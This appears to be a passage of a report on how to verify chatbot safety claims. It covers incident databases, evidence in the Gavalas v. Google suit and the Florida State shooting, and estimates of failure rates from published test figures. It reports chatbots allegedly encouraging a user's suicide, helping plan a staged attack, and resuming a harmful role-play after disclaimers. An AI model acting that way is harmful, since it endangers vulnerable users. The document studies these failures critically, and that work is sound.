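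The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but some of its entries combine many events. Of its twelve matches for 2025, six were individual cases and three were the safety tests mentioned earlier. The other three each covered many events: a professional body's warning about chatbots, a review of harmful chatbot personas, and OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers had a language model estimate how many harms the twelve entries contained, and it gave a range of 10,014 to 110,025. Nearly all of these came from the persona review and OpenAI's statement. A company that publishes a candid figure can therefore look far more dangerous in such a count than one that publishes nothing.

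A chatbot's reply in a safety test can be good evidence that it breaks its developer's rules, and sometimes better evidence than a lawsuit, because the tester kept the whole exchange. But the tester chose the prompts and may have tried hundreds. If a database adds three test results to six real cases, the total measures neither what the public experienced nor how the chatbot behaved under test.

The design of these databases can also leave an entry out of date after a court rules on the allegation. The AI Incident Database can attach later reports and company responses to an old entry, but none of the core fields that Krawczyk and colleagues list records how a case ended. If a court dismissed a suit and no contributor sent in the story, the title would keep the word "allegedly" indefinitely. The OECD monitor could record a ruling as a separate entry and leave the original unchanged. Nobody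 seems to have measured how often either happens.

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who can make themselves heard, and to miss harms that are slow, private or hard to attribute to AI. Press interest also distorts the number of reports per incident. At least a dozen of the 45 reports on Tumbler Ridge cover OpenAI's apology.

Editors can counteract the tilt, but doing so creates other distortions. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton describes working backwards through Kosovo's local press after noticing reports of manipulated election videos there. The resulting cluster of Kosovo incidents reflects his research, not a wave of harm. He gives the same warning about all 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. Eleven of them fall under chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks. These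 eleven don't show that chatbots did unusual harm that summer, because at least eight concern events from 2024 or 2025 and one is about an AI-generated video.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some events twice is likely to give a reasonable lower bound. This is probably right for the total amount of harm, since they estimate that millions of conversations failed in 2025. The argument doesn't apply to a claim by one developer, because three duplicate entries about the same ChatGPT user represent at most one failure, and none if the allegation is wrong.

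### Matching new reports to old incidents

Software might remove some of the duplicates. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, built a program that suggests which existing incident a new report belongs to. It turns the title and text of each report and incident into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, then ranks the incidents by how close they are to the new report, for an editor to check. It compares the report with the whole archive, so it has no four-day limit.

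The team used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the AI Incident Database, keeping 475 reports for the final test. The program's top three suggestions included the right incident 98.2% of the time. This rate fell to 77.2% with titles alone, and was 58.4% for a standard keyword search. The team also trained the program on successively larger batches of reports in the order they had appeared. Accuracy started at 92.1%, dipped to 88.3% at the third batch and ended at 95.3%.

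These are good results for a tool that helps an editor, but they don't show that a program could do the grouping alone. Every report in the test already belonged to an incident in the database, so the program never had to recognise a new one. That is the hard part with chatbots, because if two families sue the same company over similar deaths, the articles about them will be similar too. A program that merged them would undercount deaths, whereas the OECD's software overcounts them. Russo and colleagues also ignored dates, categories and other structured data, which might separate such cases, and had yet to try the program in the editors' daily work.

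### Fields for comparing an entry with a claim

Better grouping would fix the counts but not the contents of each entry. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, and one is unlikely to settle what an entry should contain. To set an entry beside a developer's claim, a checker would need at least these fields:

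- The dates of the conversation, separate from the date of the harm. They determine which model and which version of the developer's rules apply.
- The product, the model version and the kind of account, including whether the company treated the user as an adult. Jiao and colleagues propose standard fields for a child's age band and for whether the child used the system at all, which would help with claims about teenagers.
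- Where the words come from: a full log, excerpts in a lawsuit, or someone's memory. The entry should also state who holds the rest.
- Separate codes for whether the reply assisted, encouraged or discouraged.
- What each safeguard did, from the crisis message to the referral.
- The type of event, so that a reader can separate a user's conversation from a journalist's test, a researcher's test or a company's statistic.
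- The status of each allegation (disputed, admitted, settled or decided by a court) and the date on which someone last checked it.
- One identifier for the underlying event, which every database would share and every later lawsuit would carry.

Editors could now fill in the type of event, the status and the shared identifier from public sources. The company would usually have to supply the model version and details of most of the safeguards. If nobody outside the company knows a detail, editors should enter "unknown", because a blank beside "human review" could mean either that no one at the company read the chat or that no one has asked.

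## Reconstructing what a chatbot said in a single incident

Database entries rarely contain the conversation itself, so anyone checking a claim about a chatbot's behaviour has to find a better record. After a death or an attack, there are usually several partial records, often released by opposing sides in court. More evidence is available than in most cases for the death of Jonathan Gavalas, who talked to Gemini, and for the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the accused student had used ChatGPT.

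### Who selects the evidence

This table ranks five kinds of record by how much they can reveal about a chatbot's words, with the strongest at the top.

| Record | Who decides what it contains | What the selection can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Full log with timestamps and model versions | Nobody, if it covers the whole account | Chats the user deleted, a second account, tone of voice |
| Logs released by prosecutors | Investigators, then the officials who redact them | Chats outside the dates requested, sometimes the chatbot's side |
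| Excerpts in a complaint | Lawyers for the victim or the family | Refusals, hotline messages, the user's own prompting, gaps between quotations |
| Press accounts | A reporter, often working from the complaint | Whatever the complaint left out, and context cut for length |
| Company summaries | The company's lawyers and press staff | The words themselves |

Even a complete written log doesn't record the emotion in a user's voice. Gavalas often spoke to Gemini aloud, and according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, the version he used could detect and respond to emotion in his voice. A coder reading the transcript may therefore not be able to tell what the model was responding to.

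Prosecutors can demand records directly from the company, which makes forgery unlikely. But they are usually building a case against the user, so they may have little interest in the chatbot's replies. In the Brazilian case that followed an OpenAI referral, the defence lawyer says investigators received only the user's half of the chat.

Lawyers drafting a complaint pick the most damaging lines they can find. The quotations are probably genuine, because American courts can sanction lawyers who invent facts and the defendant usually has the original. The verbs the lawyers use around the quotations are less reliable. Wallman's *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide* reproduces the Gavalas lawyers' summary, in which Gemini "pushed" him towards an attack and "drove him to take his own life". Those are conclusions about cause, which nobody can establish from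 the chatbot's replies alone.

A press account's reliability depends on what the reporter read. Much of the coverage of Gavalas paraphrases the complaint, but the Journal's reporter also reviewed chat transcripts, so her article is better evidence than the complaint on some points.

Company summaries rank last because they seldom quote the chatbot, even though the company holds the fullest record. Outsiders have to rely on them when a company withholds the logs, as OpenAI did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A specific statement in a summary can still be useful evidence, because an opponent who has the log could easily expose a false one. In any kind of record, a detail deserves extra weight when it hurts the side that released it.

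### From a transcript to a finding

A checker can turn any of these records into a finding in five steps.

1. Fix the claim as it stood on the date of the conversation, from an archived copy if the developer has since edited the page. Google published its sentence about Gemini's design in March 2026, five months after Gavalas died. A better yardstick is Google's guidelines for Gemini as they read between August and October 2025. Test results need the same care. Angelo (2026), in *Google’s AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love*, notes that Google's statement links to an evaluation in which only Gemini 3 passed every critical test, but Gavalas had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro.
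2. Obtain the longest record available, and note where it came from and where it breaks off. If two sources quote the same reply, compare them. Press accounts of one of Gemini's last replies to Gavalas put different sentences after the same opening line, with ellipses between them, so a reader can't tell whether the words come from one message or several.
3. Code every reply, including the dull ones, for whether it assists, encourages or discourages, and keep violence separate from self-harm. Two people should do this independently. They need to read the earlier messages but should preferably not know how the case ended, because a line about rest or peace looks much worse to someone who knows that the user died.
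4. Note each visible safeguard, such as a refusal, a crisis message or a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, and how the conversation continued. A hotline number that ends the discussion is a different event from one that the same story follows a minute later. The chatbot's own assurances don't count. Gavalas once asked Gemini about its guardrails, and it replied that safeguards kept their conversations safe, but that reply was just more generated text.
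5. List what remains unknown and who could supply it. For most safeguards behind the scenes, that will be the company.

If a log has thousands of messages and a checker doesn't have time to code every reply, they could code all the replies from a few randomly chosen days, plus all those within an hour of a threat or a mention of suicide. The random days give some idea of how the chatbot normally behaved.

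### Gavalas v. Google

Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, started using Gemini in August 2025 for everyday tasks like shopping and travel planning. The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, a news report on the complaint, reports that he switched to voice on August 12, Gemini gained a memory of past chats the next day, and two days later he paid for access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. He died on October 2.

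His father told the Journal that he found the chat logs on his son's computer about two weeks later, and that they came to 2,000 printed pages. NDTV's *Google's AI chatbot Gemini involved in a tragic suicide case* reports more than 1,000 messages on a single day. But the public has mostly excerpts, and the Herald notes that the complaint provides neither full transcripts nor the context of the conversations.

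The next table codes seven of the replies that journalists have described. Some of the wording comes from court papers, as reported by Beck of the newsletter Court Watch. The codes are provisional because a longer record could change several of them.

| Reported reply from Gemini | Where the account comes from | Assists | Encourages | Discourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent him to a storage facility to stage a "catastrophic accident" | Complaint, in Miami Herald | Yes | Yes | No |
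| Offered to find him an arms broker | Complaint, in Miami Herald | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Called off the mission when no truck appeared | Complaint, in Beck | No | No | Doubtful |
| Advised him on farewell letters and videos | Complaint, in Beck; partly transcripts, in To Vima | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Answered his fear of dying with "You are choosing to arrive" | Complaint, in Miami Herald | No | Yes | No |
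| Told him to seek help and gave a suicide hotline | Transcripts, in To Vima | No | No | Yes |
| Said that it was a language model in a fictional role-play | Transcripts, in To Vima | No | No | No |

A code is doubtful if two careful readers would probably disagree on it. An offer to find an arms broker isn't usable help until the chatbot names one. Gemini stopped the user for the day when it called off the mission, but the reason it gave, that government agents had spotted him, was part of the story and not an argument against violence. According to the Herald, Gemini sent him back to the same place on October 1.

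The farewell letters show why coders should ignore a reporter's label. Beck writes that Gemini helped write a suicide note, but the passage he quotes is advice on what the letters and videos should convey. Either would count as assistance, but someone searching the log for a drafted note might not find one.

In response to the complaint, Google says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and gave him a crisis hotline "many times". The family's lawyers allege that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and that Google never restricted it. These statements and the quotations in the complaint can all be true. A 2,000-page conversation could include some replies that gave a hotline number and others that urged him on, and a flag doesn't necessarily change what the user sees.

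Journalists' reports on the transcripts support this reading. Several times, Gemini reminded Gavalas that it was a language model engaged in role-play, and then the scenario resumed. NDTV reports at least 12 attempts to intervene, along with multiple hotline suggestions. Twelve attempts in 2,000 pages would average about one every 170 pages, but many of those pages may have needed no intervention.

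The complaint, at least as journalists have paraphrased it, doesn't entirely match the chat transcripts. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports an allegation that Gemini didn't refer Gavalas to a hotline. The article places this right after a sentence about the hours following his death, so the lawyers may have meant only the end of the chat. The Herald also reports their allegation that Gemini offered no help when he wrote that he was terrified. But the Journal's reporter found a couple of hotline referrals in the transcripts of the final conversation. If the transcripts are authentic, Google is right that Gemini gave him the hotline.

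The lawyers' claim that "no self-harm detection was triggered", which Angelo quotes, is harder to reconcile with their own count of 38 flags. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* describes these as "sensitive query" flags related to self-harm and violence, which sounds very much like detection. The wiki isn't a strong source, though. It calls this the first wrongful-death suit to blame a chatbot directly for a user's death, and doesn't mention Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide. Fortune reports that the Gavalas family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, was already representing them. A general filter may have raised the flags while a separate self-harm detector wasn't triggered, and the model may have given the hotline number because it was trained to, as OpenAI says ChatGPT is, but only Google could confirm this.

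The order of the messages may matter more than any count. Beck, following the court papers, places Gemini's line about "the finish line" in Gavalas's final moments. In the Journal's account, Gemini wrote it earlier that day, about two hours before the chat stops, and the hotline referrals seem to come later. A reader who saw only the excerpts would think Gemini's last message encouraged him, and one who saw only Google's statement wouldn't learn that there had been a countdown to his death. Neither source gives the last ten replies in order, though they are probably the most important ones in the case.

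The full log would settle several other disputes:

- Who started the story. The lawyers say that Gemini adopted a persona Gavalas hadn't asked for, while the Journal reports that he named the chatbot Xia, and NDTV that he repeatedly steered it back into fiction.
- What Gemini said about role-play. The complaint quotes it denying that this was a "role playing experience", and the transcripts contain reminders that it was. The dates would show whether the denial came before the reminders, after them or in between.
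- What followed each hotline message, and how soon. Google's lawyers say that Gemini once tried to end the conversation over concern for his safety and that Gavalas replied that it had misinterpreted him. The reply to code is the one after that.

But the log probably wouldn't be enough to explain the 38 flags. If Google supplies the time of each flag, the family can use their copy to find what Gavalas wrote around then, but not what score triggered the flag or whether anyone at Google read the chat. The lawyers allege that "no human ever intervened," but someone could have read the chat without intervening.

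The number of hotline messages matters less under Google's own rules than in the public argument. If Google's guidelines at the time had the same wording as the current ones, a single authentic reply encouraging suicide would break them, however many good replies surrounded it. Such a reply still wouldn't disprove that Google designed Gemini not to suggest self-harm.

The suit is in federal court in San Jose, California (case 5:26-cv-01849). Google has moved to dismiss it, and the judge had not ruled by May 2026, when Court Watch published Beck's account. If the case survives the motion, the lawyers can demand Google's records of the flags, which may otherwise never become public.

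### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The Associated Press reports in *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (2025) that the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder.

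The public record is better here than in the Gavalas case because logs of Ikner's ChatGPT conversations have been released, but the two sides describe them differently. Florida prosecutors say the logs show ChatGPT giving significant advice. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote" harm.

These descriptions are compatible, since the prosecutors are talking about assisting and OpenAI mainly denies encouraging. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to rob a bank, then asks when it closes. A factual, neutral answer based on public information would help him without encouraging him. A coder would mark it "assists: yes, encourages: no", and OpenAI's statement about it would be accurate.

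The fact that the information was public matters more for judging how much difference ChatGPT made. If anyone could have found the answer in a minute, the attack might well have happened without the chatbot. That is a reasonable argument about causation and perhaps about legal liability, but it doesn't make the answer any less usable.

Lawsuits over the FSU shooting make two different allegations about ChatGPT. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports a woman's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. A coder who found no encouragement in the logs would have addressed only the second allegation.

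OpenAI's Model Spec dated April 11, 2025 was in force on the day of the shooting, and it prohibited models from facilitating or encouraging illicit behaviour. The February 2025 version, which covers chats before April 11, had the same rule. The October 2025 version, which defines forbidden help, came six months after the shooting, and OpenAI's statement about "zero tolerance" for violence came a year after it, so neither applies.

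The rule against facilitating doesn't forbid every fact that a criminal could use, because ChatGPT could then answer almost nothing. Checking whether ChatGPT broke the rule therefore requires logs that show what Ikner had revealed before each answer. Beck reports that Ikner told ChatGPT he was lonely, bullied, depressed and upset that his romantic overtures had failed. A good reply would have taken this distress seriously, but the messages by themselves reveal no plan to hurt anyone, and a great many people who write such things never hurt anyone.

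A coder should look for the earliest message from which a sensible reader would have inferred a plan, then code the factual answers before and after it separately. If all the useful answers came before that message, OpenAI's account is fair and ChatGPT probably followed the rule. If some came after, ChatGPT broke the rule, however neutral its tone. The turning point is harder to place when several messages together reveal a plan but none does alone. Two coders could then reasonably choose different days, so they should report a range. They would also need to know whether ChatGPT had access to the earlier chats when it answered the later ones, which a printed log may not show.

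In its motion to dismiss the woman's suit, OpenAI argued that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no obligation to warn anyone. Part of that argument can be checked against the logs. If they contain a clear statement of intent, the information had reached OpenAI's systems, though not necessarily its staff. Without such a statement, OpenAI's position looks much stronger.

Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the shooting. The company argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. A judge could accept both points without deciding whether any reply broke OpenAI's rule. Florida is suing the company in a separate civil case.

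The criminal trial might make more of the conversations public, but not soon. It was due to begin on October 19, 2026, after two earlier delays. WTXL, a Tallahassee television station, reports that it will now start on June 8, 2027, because the defence still has many issues to work through, including Ikner's mental status. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, and the state attorney, Jack Campbell, said the trial could last three weeks and involve hundreds of potential witnesses. Either side could use the chats as evidence of Ikner's state of mind, in which case the jury would focus on what he wrote and treat ChatGPT's replies as background.

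## Estimating failure rates from reported incidents

A full log can show that a chatbot gave one bad reply, but most safety claims concern how often bad replies happen. One equation links the incidents that people read about to the rate they want to know:

*reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × reporting fraction*

The number of publicly reported incidents equals exposure times the failure rate times the reporting fraction. Exposure is the number of conversations or users in which a given failure could have happened, the failure rate is failures divided by exposure, and the reporting fraction is the share of failures that reach a public record. An incident database provides only the number of reported incidents, so anyone who wants the failure rate has to find exposure and the reporting fraction somewhere else.

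Suppose people have 1 million conversations about suicide with a chatbot in one year. If 1% of them go badly and one bad conversation in a thousand becomes public, the databases gain 10 incidents. The next year the company halves the failure rate, but people have 4 million conversations, so the databases gain 20 incidents. If a famous lawsuit also makes families and journalists three times as likely to report what they find, the count rises to 60.

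Reported incidents can rise while the failure rate falls, as happened with self-driving cars in the United States. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes reported to the federal regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

One authentic incident disproves a claim that a chatbot never fails in a particular way, but it is very weak evidence about whether the chatbot rarely does, because the estimated failure rate depends on what share of failures become public. For example, suppose there is one public report from a year with 12 million relevant conversations. If one failure in ten becomes public, there were probably about ten failures, which is less than one per million conversations. If only one failure in a million becomes public, there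 were probably about a million failures, or one in every twelve conversations. Most people would accept "rarely" in the first case and reject it in the second. The same uncertainty applies when there are no reports.

A bad reply is far more likely to become public if it precedes a death, so a reporting fraction estimated from deaths does not apply to bad replies in general.

### A question with a denominator

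Mengesha and colleagues built their framework to keep these quantities apart, borrowing from epidemiologists, who also work with incomplete reports and populations of unknown size. An analyst starts with a monitoring question that has four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the risk, which countable event is the harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

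1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as the crash reports.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result.

Comparing reports from two periods can show how the number of failures changed even if nobody knows what fraction of failures reaches the press, as long as that fraction stays the same. For example, if one failure in 100,000 is reported in both years, twice as many reports means twice as many failures. A burst of media interest makes the comparison misleading because it raises the fraction that gets reported.

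The two trends together place each risk in one of five categories. A risk is "escalating" if the number of people exposed and the harm per exposure are both rising, and "receding" if both are falling. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, and "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising. If the evidence can't establish the direction of both trends, the risk is "unclassifiable". "Mitigating" can sound too reassuring, because total harm still grows if exposure rises faster than harm per exposure falls.

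### Self-harm conversations in the United States

The team's main example concerns conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No public source counts these conversations or the ones that fail, so the team built a second-tier estimate in three steps.

The first step was to estimate how many Americans use chatbots. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, of whom roughly 18% were American. Dividing the number of American users by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services gave a total of about 34 million weekly American chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

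Second, they needed the share of users who have such conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots gives about 51,000 Americans a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025.

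Third, they assumed that the share of undesired replies was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. They based these figures on OpenAI's published test results for successive default models.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations that failed | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
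| Failure rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The failure rate is the second row divided by the first. The paper prints the final quotient as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but its answer of 0.55 is about right. Failures rose by two-thirds while the failure rate fell by nearly half, so the team classifies the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence.

They also attached probabilities to the result. They assumed a 95% chance that the true number of failures in each year was between half and twice their estimate, and that true exposure was within a factor of 1.5 of theirs. A program drew values from these ranges many times and recorded which way each trend went. The final probabilities were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

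Most of the 31.6% "unclassifiable" weight is a penalty that the team adds when the draws disagree about the direction of change. Reworking the team's formulas shows that the failure rate fell in about 82% of the draws, rose in about 14% and barely moved in the other 4%. The ranges are rough judgements. If the estimates of failures could be wrong by a factor of ten, the same formulas would give about 73% unclassifiable. On the other hand, the program may overstate the uncertainty because it draws the errors for the two years independently, even though a mistake in the 0.15% would affect both years and largely cancel out.

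Annual totals hide large changes in the number of failures. Under the team's own assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week failed in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025, even though exposure had grown sevenfold. In between, failures peaked at roughly 140,000 a week in July 2025, just before the assumed failure share dropped. The average of 0.33 does not match any chatbot in use that year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that their method treats a spike and its reversal as a steady change.

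### Four million failures and twelve entries

The team's 12 matches in the AI Incident Database for 2025 and the 4 million failures are counts of different things, so their ratio, one entry per 330,000 failures, is not the reporting fraction.

The 4 million are conversations, while only six of the 12 database entries are about individual people, and one person may have had dozens of bad conversations before anybody noticed. If each affected user had 20, the 4 million conversations would come from 200,000 people, and six cases would mean that about one in 33,000 of those people appeared in the database. Nobody knows the real number of conversations per person, because the 0.15% is a weekly share of users and can include the same user in many weeks.

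Most of the entries also involve suicide, self-harm or a lawsuit, but a conversation can count as a failure without any of these. A conversation fails if the chatbot doesn't discourage self-harm, so the estimate doesn't mean that chatbots urged Americans to hurt themselves 4 million times.

The change between the two years is a little more informative. Individual cases in the database tripled, from two in 2024 to six in 2025, while estimated failures rose by a factor of 1.7. If both figures are right, the share of failures that were reported nearly doubled. That is plausible, because the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents in August 2025 taught many people to look for chat logs. But with so few cases, chance could easily produce the same change. The team's own rule is to infer no trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either year, and this one had two in 2024.

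### How much rests on OpenAI's figures

The estimate's biggest weakness is the failure share. OpenAI chose test conversations likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. The estimate still applies similar rates to every conversation about suicide. If ordinary conversations go wrong a tenth as often as the test ones, the 2025 total falls from 4 million to 400,000.

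The trend could still be valid despite this problem if ordinary and difficult conversations improved at about the same pace. OpenAI has tested whether they usually do. In *deployment simulation*, its researchers take past conversations with an older model, have a new model rewrite the last reply, and count the bad replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares this method with hard test prompts for kinds of bad behaviour whose real frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts, which is barely better than chance.

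For self-harm in 2025, OpenAI's two measures agree. Its automated grader scored the October version of GPT-5 as 91% compliant on hard conversations, up from 77% for the August version, so failures fell by about 61%. The company separately estimated that non-compliant replies fell by 65% as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% would be 87% fewer. The clinicians graded a different set of replies, which may explain part of the gap.

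Extending one company's numbers to all chatbots is also risky. Around 40% of chatbot use was outside ChatGPT by the end of 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues note that Google had published no comparable share for Gemini as of May 2026. Character.AI had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, many of them teenagers, and it designs its characters to be engaging and agreeable. There is no particular reason to think those characters improved on the same dates as ChatGPT.

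Changing the assumptions roughly tests how much these two problems matter. If the clinicians' 52% applied from August 2025 onwards, the failure rate for the year would be about 0.43 instead of 0.33. If other companies' chatbots didn't improve, it would also be about 0.43, and with both changes it would be about 0.49. All three estimates are still below 0.60, so the direction of the trend is more believable than the size of the fall. The total of 4 million is the least believable figure.

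False positives can also inflate the exposure figure. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 150 users in 100,000 have such a conversation. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 220 people, about 100 of them by mistake. The published share would then be 0.22% instead of 0.15%.

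The estimate is still not an independent check on OpenAI, because the company defined a desirable reply, chose the test conversations, built the automated grader and decided which results to publish. Even its outside clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so a difference of a few points between models may depend on who did the grading. In OpenAI's favour, it published the 0.15% figure voluntarily, even though the number reflected poorly on it. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February. If the share is still 0.15%, that is about 1.35 million people a week.

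The independent study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. They failed to do so in the other 43.6%, not far from the 60% that Mengesha and colleagues assumed for the older models. But the logs come from conversations that had gone badly wrong in other ways, so they can't show how chatbots treat the typical person in distress.

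Surveys are another way to estimate failure rates without relying on developers. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked 202 people, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, about their use of chatbots for emotional support. The researchers recorded whether a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. A survey like this can find failures that were never reported in the news, and because it counts people, its results are easier to compare with individual cases in incident databases. However, it relies on memory and excludes people who have died.

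### What developers have published since

OpenAI's newer figures come mostly from system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) comes closest to a real failure rate. Using deployment simulation, the company forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break OpenAI's harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. It also forecast that disallowed mental health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns. The forecasts cover the model's output before filters or other safeguards act on it, and the sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

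These percentages are shares of all conversation turns, including requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets. To find out how often ChatGPT fails people in distress, a reader would have to divide by the share of turns that involve distress. OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania can't be used for this, because dividing 0.02% by 0.01% gives an impossible failure rate of 200%. The newer 0.02% figure presumably covers more than psychosis and mania.

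System cards also give scores on hard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, includes a test in which another program plays a distressed user over a long conversation. Sol scored 90.1% on self-harm, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. Since the score counts individual replies, a test conversation with 20 replies would contain about two bad ones on average. OpenAI reported that the drop was statistically significant, but it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried Sol with real users. It said it would investigate the discrepancy.

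Live trials can also be too small to detect an increase in undesired replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that such replies were so rare, and the company's trials so small, that the results had wide error bars.

In the figures Anthropic published for Claude in December 2025, the failure rate depends heavily on which conversations were tested. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. In a third test, it continued real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly, and responded appropriately 91% of the time. The smaller Sonnet 4.5 failed 1.3% of the time on the first test and 27% on the third, about 20 times as often. Any of these rates could be the right one for some claim, but none can be taken as the rate for Claude's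 actual users, because Anthropic doesn't say how common each kind of conversation is.

| Published figure | Self-harm | Violence towards others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, hard prompts | 94.5% acceptable | 93.4% acceptable |
| OpenAI, August 2026: updated Sol, hard prompts | 93.4% acceptable | 95.9% acceptable |
| OpenAI, August 2026: updated Sol, simulated users | 90.1% acceptable | None given |
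| Anthropic, December 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, single messages | 98.6% appropriate | None given |
| Anthropic, December 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, longer scenarios | 86% appropriate | None given |

Readers can't use the rows to rank the two companies, because the companies use different prompts and define a good reply differently. Even OpenAI's two sets of hard-prompt scores don't reliably show a trend, since the August scores come from the model's lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards in general.

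Nearly all these tests examine the model without the product's safeguards, so the product may do better. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic reported some regressions in how its newest models handled suicide and self-harm, and said that updates to the system instructions on claude.ai had largely dealt with these and some other issues.

### Violence towards others

Violence is much harder to estimate. OpenAI's category "violent illicit behavior" covers violent ideation, violent role-play and help with violent acts, so even its scores on hard prompts combine replies that help with violence and replies to people who are only angry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent becomes clear only from the whole conversation. In May 2026 OpenAI also reported a 52% improvement in safe responses about harming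 others when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. Without a starting rate, this could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to about 30% or from 60% to about 91%.

The study of delusional spirals is one of the few outside sources with a rate for violence. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper is inconsistent about how often they encouraged it, giving 33.3% in one place and 17% for encouraging or facilitating violence in another. Either figure would be alarming in ordinary use, but as with self-harm, these users are far from typical.

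Data on exposure, meaning how often users talk to chatbots about hurting someone else, seems to be missing altogether. OpenAI has published the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, but apparently no equivalent figure for violence. Its April 2026 statement on violence describes detection, review and bans but doesn't give the number of conversations that reach any of those stages. Google and Anthropic don't appear to have published these figures either.

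A company could count such conversations, but the count would miss people who hide their intentions. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they applied their method to AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake investment scams. Both questions were unclassifiable because attackers don't identify themselves and failed attacks often go unreported. Someone planning a shooting may likewise ask only questions that look harmless. If the logs become available, the few public cases, such as Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge, can test a claim that a chatbot never assists with violence. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without a figure for exposure.

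## Testing chatbots from outside the company

In an outside test, people without access to company records try the public product. They can't count how often users talk to the chatbot about hurting someone, but they can start such a conversation themselves and see how the chatbot answers. Testers know how many conversations they held and keep every reply, so their data avoid the two biggest gaps in incident databases. But the failure rate they measure applies only to their own prompts, which may be much harder or easier than what real users write.

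### Building a test

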